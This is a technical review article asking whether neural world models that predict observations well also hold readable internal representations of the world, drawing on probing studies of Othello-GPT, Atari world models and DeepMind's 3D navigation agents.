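# Do learned world models that predict well also represent the world well?

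## What the two qualities measure, and why they were expected to go together

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, will observe next, usually given the agent's action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by this function rather than by a particular design. The model takes a history of observations and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts how the relevant parts of the environment will change. The forecast may be an image, a string of tokens (discrete symbols that some models use to encode their data) or only a vector of numbers. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the modern form of the idea in 2018 with an agent whose controller learned in an environment simulated by such a network.

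Many researchers expect a world model that predicts well to also represent the world well. A network would seem to need something like a map to predict the view around a corner, and an object's position and speed to predict its fall. Prediction quality is how closely the model's forecasts match what happens. Representation quality is how well, and in what form, an outside observer can read facts about the world from the model's internal activations. Researchers measure the two differently, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

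### Encoder, predictor and planner

Most world models have two parts. The encoder turns observations into a latent state, the vector of activations in which the model summarises what it has observed. The predictor moves that latent state forward in time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the two as

zₜ = h(x₁…xₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁) and ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ),

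where x stands for observations, a for actions, h for the encoder and f for the predictor, and the hat marks a predicted quantity. The encoder usually needs more than the latest observation. A single photograph of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed.

A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each step starts from the previous prediction rather than a new observation. Rollouts make a world model useful for planning, most commonly through model-predictive control. In this scheme, the agent encodes its current view and an image of the goal, samples hundreds of candidate action sequences, and rolls each one out in the model. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scoring rule, which favors candidates whose predicted final latent state is close to the goal's latent state. The planner samples new candidates around the best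 ones, repeats this a few times, starts to carry out the best sequence, and then plans again from what it observes. Other agents use a policy, a rule for choosing actions, instead of searching. They train the policy on imagined rollouts or give it the latent state as a summary of the past.

### Measures of prediction quality

| Measure | What it compares | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error or likelihood | The forecast image, or the forecast distribution over images, with the image that arrives | Squared brightness difference, or bits |
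| Token accuracy | The model's next symbol with the symbol that follows, or with the set of valid ones | Per cent |
| Latent error | The predicted latent state with the encoder's latent state for the real next observation | Squared distance, on a scale the encoder sets |
| Rollout error | Any of these after many steps without new observations | As above, one value per horizon |

These scores do not convert into one another, and even two scores of the same kind may not be comparable. For example, if a network halves every number in its latent states, its squared latent error falls to a quarter, although the states contain the same information as before. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, rule out comparing latent errors across models because each model learns its own latent scale.

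Prediction targets also differ. A pixel loss penalizes errors in every leaf and shadow. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead predicts the encoder's features of a future observation. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that this lets the latent state discard whatever is unpredictable in feature space. A low latent error may therefore mean that the predictor is good or that the encoder has discarded what was hard to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives nearly the same vector for every input. When Min and colleagues induced collapse, latent error fell by four orders of magnitude while planning success dropped on every task.

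One remedy is to translate predictions into physical units. Cheung and He train a decoder to turn latent states of real observations into known quantities such as positions and angles. They then freeze the decoder and apply it to both the encoder's latent state for the real next observation and the predictor's forecast of that state. The error in the first case measures how much the representation had already lost. The difference between the two errors measures how much error the predictor added, which is zero for a perfect predictor regardless of the decoder.

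A second remedy is to use R², the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction recovers:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of always guessing the mean).

A value of 1 means the prediction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than predicting the mean, and negative values mean it is worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute the measure between the latent states predicted at the end of a rollout and those the encoder infers from what actually happened. This corrects for the arbitrary scale of the latent states but not for collapse, since a nearly empty latent state can still be easy to forecast. They therefore pair the measure with a direct test of what the latent state contains.

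### Reading a latent state with a probe

That test is a probe, a small decoder that learns to recover a known fact from frozen latent states. The experimenter first trains the world model and fixes its weights, then runs it on new data and records each latent state with the true fact, which a simulator can supply. The experimenter trains the probe on these pairs and scores it on held-out data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, for example, use a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They train it on 80% of the recorded episodes and test it on the rest, splitting by whole episodes so that near-identical neighbouring frames don't appear in both sets. Training the probe does not change the world model. In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) drew overhead maps from the latent state of an agent that had been trained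 only on first-person views.

A probe's score means little by itself. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with. Three comparisons are common.

The first is with the raw inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count an internal model as "learned" only if no equally simple decoder finds the same fact in the input data. They cite Floris Takens's theorem that if a system has n dimensions and a single number is measured from it at each moment, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive measurements are enough to reconstruct a smoothly warped copy of the full state. A network that only stored its recent inputs could therefore appear to have discovered the hidden dynamics, and the condition excludes such cases.

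Experimenters also run the probe on an untrained network with random weights. In the studies Belinkov reviews, probes could decode a good deal of information from random features, so only the trained network's improvement over this baseline reflects learning.

The remaining comparison replaces the true labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced such control tasks because a flexible probe may memorise its training examples. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it that way. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result on a parity task, where the fact to recover has two possible values. Control probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while real probes reached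 at least 99.97%. The baselines can also lead to different conclusions. In a language model that Hewitt and Liang examined, probes on one layer identified parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but with much higher selectivity.

Researchers disagree about how powerful the probe should be. Linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, which is a reason to prefer them. But Belinkov cites work by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that when a linear probe fails to find a fact, this is weak evidence that the fact is absent, because it may be in another layer or encoded nonlinearly.

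### Present, readable, used, well arranged

Part of the dispute disappears when we separate two questions that probes are used to answer. The first is whether a representation contains a piece of information at all, and a strong decoder is the right tool for testing that. The second is whether the information is easy to read, which depends on its form. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show the difference by passing a simulator's exact state through a fixed, reversible nonlinear scrambling. A nonlinear probe still recovers everything, but a linear one does poorly.

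Neither result shows that the model uses the fact. The latent state may hold the fact in one part while the predictor reads only another. Only an intervention, changing the activations and watching the output, can settle this. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and contained a single neuron tracking whether the writer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at one made the network generate positive text, and fixing it at zero made the text negative.

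A planner that scores candidates by how close they come to the goal in latent space also needs physically close situations to be close in that space. A probe does not test for this, since it can stretch and reweight the latent state. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, Min and colleagues replaced the predicted outcomes with the encoder's latent states for the real ones. The latent distance to the goal was still uninformative about the physical distance in all five model families they tested, so a better predictor would not have helped.

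### Why a perfect predictor must carry a belief state

The theoretical argument for expecting the two qualities to go together is based on the belief state, a summary of the past that keeps all the information the past contains about the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines this exactly as a summary for which any bounded function of the future has the same expected value given the summary as given the whole history.

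In a world with hidden states, the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far is such a summary, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses "belief state" in this sense. Suppose an agent is in room A with probability 0.8 and in room B with probability 0.2, and that its next view will show a window with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. The best forecast for a window is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If a window does appear, the probability of room A rises to 0.72 / 0.74, or about 97%, and the next forecast uses this updated probability. So the belief state has to contain all the information needed for later forecasts, not just the number 0.74.

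Gregor and colleagues set out why one-step prediction should be enough to produce such a state. Take a recurrent model, which computes each new state bₜ₊₁ only from the old state bₜ and the newest observation (and the action, left out here for brevity). The probability of any future sequence factorises into one-step probabilities:

p(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂, … | past) = p(xₜ₊₁ | bₜ) × p(xₜ₊₂ | bₜ₊₁) × …

Every later state on the right-hand side follows from bₜ and the observations in the future sequence. So if each one-step probability is exactly correct, bₜ alone determines the probability of every possible future, which makes it a belief state. If two pasts led to the same bₜ but their possible futures had different probabilities, the model would still make the same forecasts for both, and at least one of those forecasts would eventually be wrong.

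The argument is sound, but it applies only to a perfect predictor. It shows that such a predictor must contain the information relevant to future observations, but not how that information is represented. The predictor may discard other facts, such as the colour of a wall that the agent will never see again.

There is some evidence that real networks represent more than the argument requires. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on next-token prediction and recovered belief states from them with a linear map. These states contained information about the entire future, not just the next token. An imperfect predictor carries a degraded version of the belief state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) planted a hidden variable in text,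 and a linear probe at the best layer recovered the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the variable's true value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

Theory guarantees less when prediction is good but not perfect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that, for worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules, a sequence model generates exactly the valid sequences if and only if its next-token predictions are exactly right about what is valid. They use a board game to show that nearly right predictions give no such assurance, since a model that ignores the board almost always names a legal move. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove that trained networks can recover the hidden variables behind their data, but the proof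 also assumes that the networks are trained on several tasks at once and are biased towards simple functions. Even then, the result depends on the network's architecture.

### The light and the door

A small example shows how wide the gap can be. An agent sees a light that is red or green with equal probability. It then walks 99 steps down a corridor where every view is fully predictable, and at the end it reaches a door of the same colour as the light. The agent has 100 predictions to make after seeing the light.

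A model that keeps the colour in its latent state gets all 100 predictions right. A model that drops the colour gets the 99 corridor views right and guesses at the door, so it averages 99.5 correct predictions out of 100. Its likelihood score is also only slightly worse, because giving the true door a probability of one half adds one bit of loss, or 0.01 bit per step over 100 predictions. But a probe for the colour of the light, applied anywhere along the corridor, is 100% accurate on the first model and 50% accurate, which is chance, on the second.

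A gap of half a percentage point in prediction thus corresponds to the full gap between ignorance and certainty on the probe. Lengthening the corridor to 999 steps makes the prediction gap ten times smaller but doesn't change the probe gap. During training, the missing colour raises the model's loss at only one step in each walk. Gregor and colleagues attribute the poor maps that next-step training forms in simulated worlds to a related weakness.

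The arithmetic behind this artificial example is general. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) consider predictors that use only the last ℓ observations. If the past and the future of a sequence share I bits of information, the best such predictor has an average loss at most I/ℓ bits per step higher than that of an ideal predictor with access to the entire past. For a process with 1,024 hidden states, I is at most 10 bits, so a window of 1,000 steps keeps the average excess loss to 0.01 bit or less, however far back the important events lie. The intuition is that whenever a prediction is bad, the actual observation reveals something about the distant past, and the amount left to reveal is limited. Sharan and colleagues read this as a partly negative result, because it makes average error a poor measure wherever long memory matters. They suggest scoring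 chosen time steps instead. In the corridor example, the two models are 50 points apart when scored only at the door.

The example assumes a recurrent model, where the state is the only way to carry information from the light to the door. A transformer can look back at its earlier inputs, so it can predict perfectly without having a belief state at every position. Hu, Ahn and colleagues prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so the model can have the same state after A as after B, then look back at the first letter when it predicts the third. Its predictions are as good as possible, but a probe of the state at the first position cannot tell which sequence it is in. Training the model to predict several future letters separately does not guarantee a belief state either. In the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB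 and SBA, the first letter determines only whether the second and third match. Each of those two letters is equally likely to be A or B whatever the first letter is, so the model can predict each one as well as possible without recording the first letter in its state.

The opposite failure, holding the information without predicting, is easier to construct. A memory that stores every past input contains every fact the agent has observed, including the colour of the light and the length of the walk. It even satisfies the formal definition of a belief state, since it trivially keeps everything in the history that bears on the future. But it makes no predictions, so some other mechanism would have to work out what comes next. A probe that recovered a map from the stored inputs would have done the mapping itself, and the comparison with raw inputs would show this. Gregor and colleagues ran into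 this problem with an agent whose memory kept all its past vectors. They thought the information was probably there but hard to extract, and concluded that they wanted a more compact representation in an easily accessible form.

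## Othello and Atari: models whose predictions come with a readable state

The best evidence that prediction can produce a usable internal picture of the world comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the trapped discs then change colour, and a disc may change colour many times. A list of the moves therefore shows which squares are filled, but finding out whose disc is on each one requires working through all the captures.

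In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer only on such lists. The network, now known as Othello-GPT, received each game as a sequence of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and learned to predict the next symbol. The data did not explicitly describe a board, colours or rules, or indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 140,000 championship games. Othello-GPT has no separate encoder and predictor, and the moves serve as both observations and actions. Researchers still use it as a test bed, most recently in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies the detection of rule violations.

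Li and colleagues measured prediction quality by how often the network's top-ranked move was illegal. The rate was 0.01% after training on random games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

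They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty from a single layer's activations. Linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on an untrained one, but probes with one hidden layer did far better. The table gives the lowest error across layers.

| Network | Top move illegal | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
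| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe's error falls from about 25% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one. The untrained network is a tougher baseline than guessing, since a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

Prediction and representation improve together down the table, but the comparison isn't clean. There were far fewer championship games, and training on them rewards imitating good play rather than knowing which moves are legal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a "myopic" one, whose computation at each position is trained only to improve the prediction at that position. The myopic network trained less stably, predicted worse and represented the board much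 less well. This fits the idea that a network represents the board partly to help with later predictions.

The network might not use the board state that the probe reads to make its predictions, so Li and colleagues tested this by editing that state. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N top-ranked moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

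This is a demanding test because the altered board determines in advance which moves the model should add to its predictions and which it should drop. An edit that merely damaged the network would not produce those changes.

### Choosing the right labels

Because linear probes did poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was fundamentally nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the poor results to the labels, which marked discs as black or white. Using the same trained network, they relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the black and white labels.

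The change matters so much because a disc's colour is the product of two facts, and a linear probe can compute only weighted sums. Let s be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then s × t, with +1 meaning black. A linear probe may therefore be unable to recover the colour even when both s and t are available to it.

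Such a probe can separate empty squares from filled ones. About 53% of squares are empty across the recorded positions, so a probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76.5% (53 + 47/2). The linear colour probes in both studies scored close to this.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear colour probe scored 74.5%, below this baseline, so knowing where the players had placed their discs was enough to explain its accuracy. The linear "mine or yours" probe scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network does represent the captures, which are the hard part. This baseline is also more informative than the untrained network that Nanda and colleagues used, where probes scored only 34% to 37%, lower than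 if they had always answered "empty".

The network's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier moves, provide independent evidence that it represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Some heads attend only to every other move, and so gather the moves of one player. Editing also became much simpler. Instead of taking many small steps, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer, pointing in the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10 when they switched a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that linear probes with the same labels also work on networks trained on variants of the rules and on mixtures of games.

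Researchers looking for gaps between prediction and representation can find one that isn't there. In this case, someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have reported that an almost perfect predictor hardly represented the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as projecting human preconceptions onto the network. They imagine a perfect physical model that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. Whether that neuron represents distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly depends on which quantity the observer considers natural.

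### A board computed by local rules

Being able to read the board from the network doesn't show how the network computes it. A person would update a mental picture of the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot do this, because it would need as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

Some researchers suspect that the network combines many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board, and never learns anything as compact as the rules of Othello. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one such rule from earlier work. If the opponent has just played A4, and discs occupy B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so it must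 sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the squares and the latest move. The trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-described neurons with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they deleted those neurons instead.

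Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move to a given square may be legal because of a diagonal line of discs in one board position and a row in another. They deleted the neurons that supposedly respond to one such pattern and measured the probability the network assigned to the move. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns. But in most positions the probability did not drop that far, and they conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

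These local rules probably don't undermine the claim that the network has a model of the board, because the decision trees take the state of the board as their input. A neuron that fires when C4 is "mine" and D4 is "yours" depends on the network having computed both facts. Singh and colleagues describe the early layers as building the board and layers 5 and 6 as using it to find legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that crude heuristics and higher-level structure can coexist in one network, and that one should ask which of them is handling a given task. The local rules still matter for reliability, because a patchwork of them can fail in a rare position that none of them covers, whereas a general procedure would not.

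The usual probes treat "mine at C4" and "mine at D4" as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and reports that the separate probe directions share structure. This would be surprising if the model encoded each square independently.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network organizes its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map that would align one model's internal states with another's. The states aligned closely, and Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probes provided. The alignment does show that different models arrive at similar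 representations, but models that had all learned the same shortcuts might align too. The edits to the represented board therefore remain better evidence about what the representation contains.

When trained on all the random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If errors were independent and occurred at the one-move rate, the two-move rate would be at most about 0.2%. Near-perfect one-step prediction is therefore weak evidence of accurate longer forecasts, even in this favourable case. None of these probes tests whether different move orders that reach the same board lead to the same predictions, which Vafa and colleagues examined separately.

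Othello also shows a small gap between predicting well and representing the board well. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Towards the end of the game, the probes recover the board less accurately. An empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a simpler calculation may be enough. The network still uses its board representation at this stage, since editing it after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. But once accurate prediction no longer depends on every disc, training puts less pressure on the network to track them all.

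### Reading the ball in Breakout

Othello-GPT receives clean symbols, but the world models that agents use usually have to start from images. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two of these models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and Pong, a simple form of table tennis. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens with an image tokenizer, and a ten-layer transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

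Zhang took the true positions and scores from each game's memory and trained probes on 10,000 frames per game. These are the R² values for linear probes on Breakout, using each model's best layer.

| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
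| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the results for the ball are informative about what the models learned. The values for the paddle and the score are near-perfect, but a linear probe reads both just as well from the pixels, so they fail the condition that Li and colleagues later set for a "learned" world model.

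The baselines for the ball also need careful interpretation. An R² far below zero is common when a probe has many inputs and few examples. Here a 64 × 64 image gives the probe at least 4,096 inputs, and five-fold cross-validation leaves 8,000 frames for training. The ball is visible in the image, so a more strongly regularised probe might locate it better. A fairer baseline is an R² of zero, which is the score for always guessing the ball's average position. Both models beat that comfortably, although more than 40% of the variation in the ball's vertical position remains unexplained.

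It is less clear that learning to predict produces the readable state. In IRIS, a probe on the tokenizer's output already recovers horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, before the transformer has predicted anything. The best transformer layer adds only 0.02. The tokenizer learns to compress and reconstruct single frames, so most of what the probe finds in IRIS comes from image compression. Zhang interprets this to mean that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles time.

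That may be right, but the probes did not test it. To predict where the ball will go next, the transformer has to add information about the ball's speed and direction. Zhang probed only positions and scores, and acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss this kind of temporal structure. A probe for the ball's velocity, run on both the tokenizer and the transformer, would be a much better test of what prediction contributes.

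DIAMOND has no separate tokenizer that could account for its probe results. A linear probe for the ball's position scores highest at the bottleneck, the narrowest point of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe scores −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so the position is still encoded there, but not in a form the linear probe can recover. As in Othello, whether the model appears to have lost the information depends on the choice of probe.

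In Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the image, linear probes recover the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

### Moving along a probe's direction

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information. A linear probe defines a direction ŵ in the latent state along which its estimate of, say, the ball's position increases fastest. The experiment shifts the activations h in layer 5 by a chosen amount α,

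h′ = h + αŵ,

and measures how much the predicted probabilities of the next tokens change. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the size of the shift and the size of the change. Zhang concludes that the representations are "functionally used".

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Pushing a network's activations further from their normal values usually changes its output more, whichever direction we choose. Zhang doesn't report the obvious control, which is to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. A correlation of 0.97 along the ball's direction would support the conclusion only if random directions had a much smaller effect.

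Zhang's measure also doesn't show whether the prediction changed in the right way. A ball in the correct new place and a smear of random pixels would get the same score if they changed the probabilities equally. In Othello, the researchers knew which moves should become legal after an edit and checked for exactly those. The corresponding test in Breakout would be to shift the latent state towards "ball further right", draw the predicted frame and check whether the ball had moved right.

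Another reason for caution is that the ball, the most important object in the game, has a modest influence on the predictions. At α = 40, a shift along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as a shift along the ball's. When Zhang instead replaced whole tokens, the most disruptive replacement was of a token in the corner of the image that contains the score and some of the bricks.

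### Five frozen models of Pong

If the ball matters so little to a model's predictions, the model may lose track of it during a rollout. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in five world models, including DIAMOND, in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They first trained each agent as usual, alternating between playing the real game, improving the world model and training the policy on imagined games. They then froze the world model and let an independently trained policy play inside it for 512 steps, with the model generating every frame.

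All five models made visible mistakes. Balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, one model lost the player's paddle, and another didn't respond properly to the player's actions. Games in the same models had looked consistent when the agents' own policies were playing, so the faults appeared only when a different player took over.

Lu and colleagues next trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

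| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern holds well beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues tested four models on 26 Atari games, and for each model the new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 games. They left out DIAMOND because of the compute it required.

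Zhang could read the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly from DIAMOND's latent states, yet a policy that learned inside another trained copy of DIAMOND lost badly in the real game. The two studies used different copies, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The results are compatible because Zhang's probe measures how well the model represents the ball's current position, while a rollout depends on thousands of small predictions about where the ball goes next.

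Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can play well with such a model because ordinary training only requires the model to supply useful practice near the situations the current policy encounters, not to be a reliable simulator. New data from the real game also keeps correcting the model. They tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect and Simulus did not decline, so the explanation is at best partial.

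The pixel loss is another likely cause. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the loss. Lu and colleagues added a term that averages the squared error over only the ball's pixels, so the ball's weight in the loss does not depend on its size. They trained models with and without this term on the same recorded games, then trained new policies on the images those models generated. The extra term raised the real-game score by between 5.8 and 12.0 points for four of the five models. STORM stayed at −21 because its main fault was responding poorly to actions, which drawing the ball more accurately does not fix. The policy trained on DIAMOND, the best of the improved models, still averaged only −1.0.

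## Agents exploring simulated rooms and cities

An agent walking through a building sees only what is in front of it, whereas the list of moves in Othello determines the whole board and a frame of Pong shows almost the whole game. To know where it is or what is behind it, the agent has to combine many views, so its latent state must hold facts that the current frame doesn't show. Three linked DeepMind studies, published between 2018 and 2020, trained agents to make predictions in simulated 3D worlds and then decoded what the agents had retained. How much they retained depended heavily on the kind of prediction they learned to make.

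### Telling the true future from a false one

Guo, Azar and colleagues began the series with *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018), which Gregor and colleagues describe as the closest work to their own. It compared two main ways of training an agent's memory. In next-frame prediction, a network predicts the next view as a single image. In action-conditional contrastive prediction, the network only has to distinguish the true future view from false ones, without generating an image.

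The contrastive method starts with a recurrent network that reads the frames and actions so far and updates a state bₜ. A second recurrent network, the simulation network, starts from bₜ and moves forward k steps. It receives the actions that the agent went on to take, but none of the frames. A small classifier then takes the simulated state sₜᵏ together with the features z of some frame, and outputs the probability D that this is the frame the agent saw k steps later. In its simplest form, training minimises

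L = −log D(sₜᵏ, z⁺) − log(1 − D(sₜᵏ, z⁻)),

where z⁺ comes from the true frame and z⁻ from a false alternative, called a negative.

Guo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each fact, such as the agent's position, its orientation and the location of objects. The probes worked on the states from both methods, and on states from a contrastive variant that did not receive the actions. The probes also recovered the agent's uncertainty, which a belief state has to include. In visually complex worlds, the contrastive method needed both to predict several steps ahead and to receive the actions. A model that does not receive the actions has to predict a view that depends on which way the agent turns as well as on what the world contains.

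Tracking position is a fairly easy test, though. A network can do it by adding up the agent's movements and correcting the total at a few landmarks, without recording much else about the agent's surroundings.

### Maps of a random city

Gregor and colleagues therefore tested for more than the agent's position. Their main test world, Random City, scatters a random number of randomly coloured boxes, called "buildings", over a flat plane at the start of each episode. A scripted policy moves the agent between randomly chosen places. There is no reward or learned behaviour, so differences between the models cannot come from one agent exploring better than another.

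They varied the training loss, the prediction horizon and the memory. The loss was contrastive, deterministic (predicting a single image) or generative (predicting a probability distribution over possible images). The horizon, the largest number of steps ahead that the model learned to predict, ranged from 1 to 12. For memory, some models had only an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. Others added a store with a new slot for every time step, or a Kanerva memory, which merges new information into a fixed number of slots.

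One probe, a one-layer network, estimated the agent's position and orientation. The other, a convolutional network, drew a map of the city from above. In the best models' maps, a building appeared when the agent first saw it and stayed after the agent turned away. When such a model simulated a turn 170 steps into an episode, it generated the right buildings as they came back into view.

Longer prediction horizons made position and map easier to decode for all three losses, up to a certain length. Position was easiest to decode with the contrastive loss at every horizon, but its maps were poor. The generative loss gave the best maps and gained the most from a longer horizon. Gregor and colleagues conclude that next-frame prediction may be enough for position and orientation, while a consistent map requires a generative model that predicts further ahead.

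In the two extreme cases the researchers illustrate, the map error (mean squared error) was about 160 for the contrastive model with a horizon of 1 and about 117 for the generative model with a Kanerva memory and a horizon of 12. This 27% reduction can't all be credited to the loss, because the memory and the horizon changed too. The separate curves for each loss support the ranking better, although they show the best runs the researchers found within a range of settings.

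Contrastive prediction therefore ranks first or well behind, depending on which fact is probed. If only position had been measured, the contrastive model would have seemed to represent the city better.

### Why the next frame teaches so little

In principle, a perfect next-frame predictor already carries a full belief state. Gregor and colleagues locate the difficulty in training. When an agent turns slightly to the left, most of the next frame is the current frame shifted by a few pixels, and only a thin strip at the edge is new. The last few frames and actions almost determine what comes next. Writing κ for the number of recent steps,

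p(xₜ₊₁ | last κ frames and actions, bₜ₋κ) ≈ p(xₜ₊₁ | last κ frames and actions).

Only the left side includes the belief state from κ steps ago. If removing it hardly changes the forecast, improving it hardly changes the loss. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with each small adjustment. The gradient with respect to the older belief state is close to zero, so training barely penalises the network for forgetting a building it passed a minute ago.

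A prediction twelve steps ahead is different because the simulation network receives no frames along the way. By then the agent may have turned to face a street it last saw much earlier. The network must rely on the belief state to predict what that street looks like, so an error in the belief state now raises the loss and training can correct it.

Whatever the horizon, the gradient to the belief state can also vanish if a powerful image model learns what frames look like in general and ignores the state it receives, so that p(x | s) ≈ p(x). Gregor and colleagues had this problem with several of the best image generators of the time, and chose a modified version of one of them, ConvDRAW. The good maps therefore depended on making the generator use its input, and a generative loss alone would not have guaranteed them.

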